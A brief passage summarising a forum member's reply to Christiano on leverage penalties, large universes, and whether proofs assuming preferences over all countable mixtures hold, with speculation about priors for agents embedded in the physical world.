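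The forum member who raised the leverage penalty in the exchange with Christiano accepted the point about large universes and said he wasn't especially keen on artificial penalties. His main objection was that Christiano's proofs assume preferences over every countable mixture. He guessed that a prior that properly described an agent as part of the physical world might make long St. Petersburg games less probable than their short descriptions suggest, but he didn't have such a prior.
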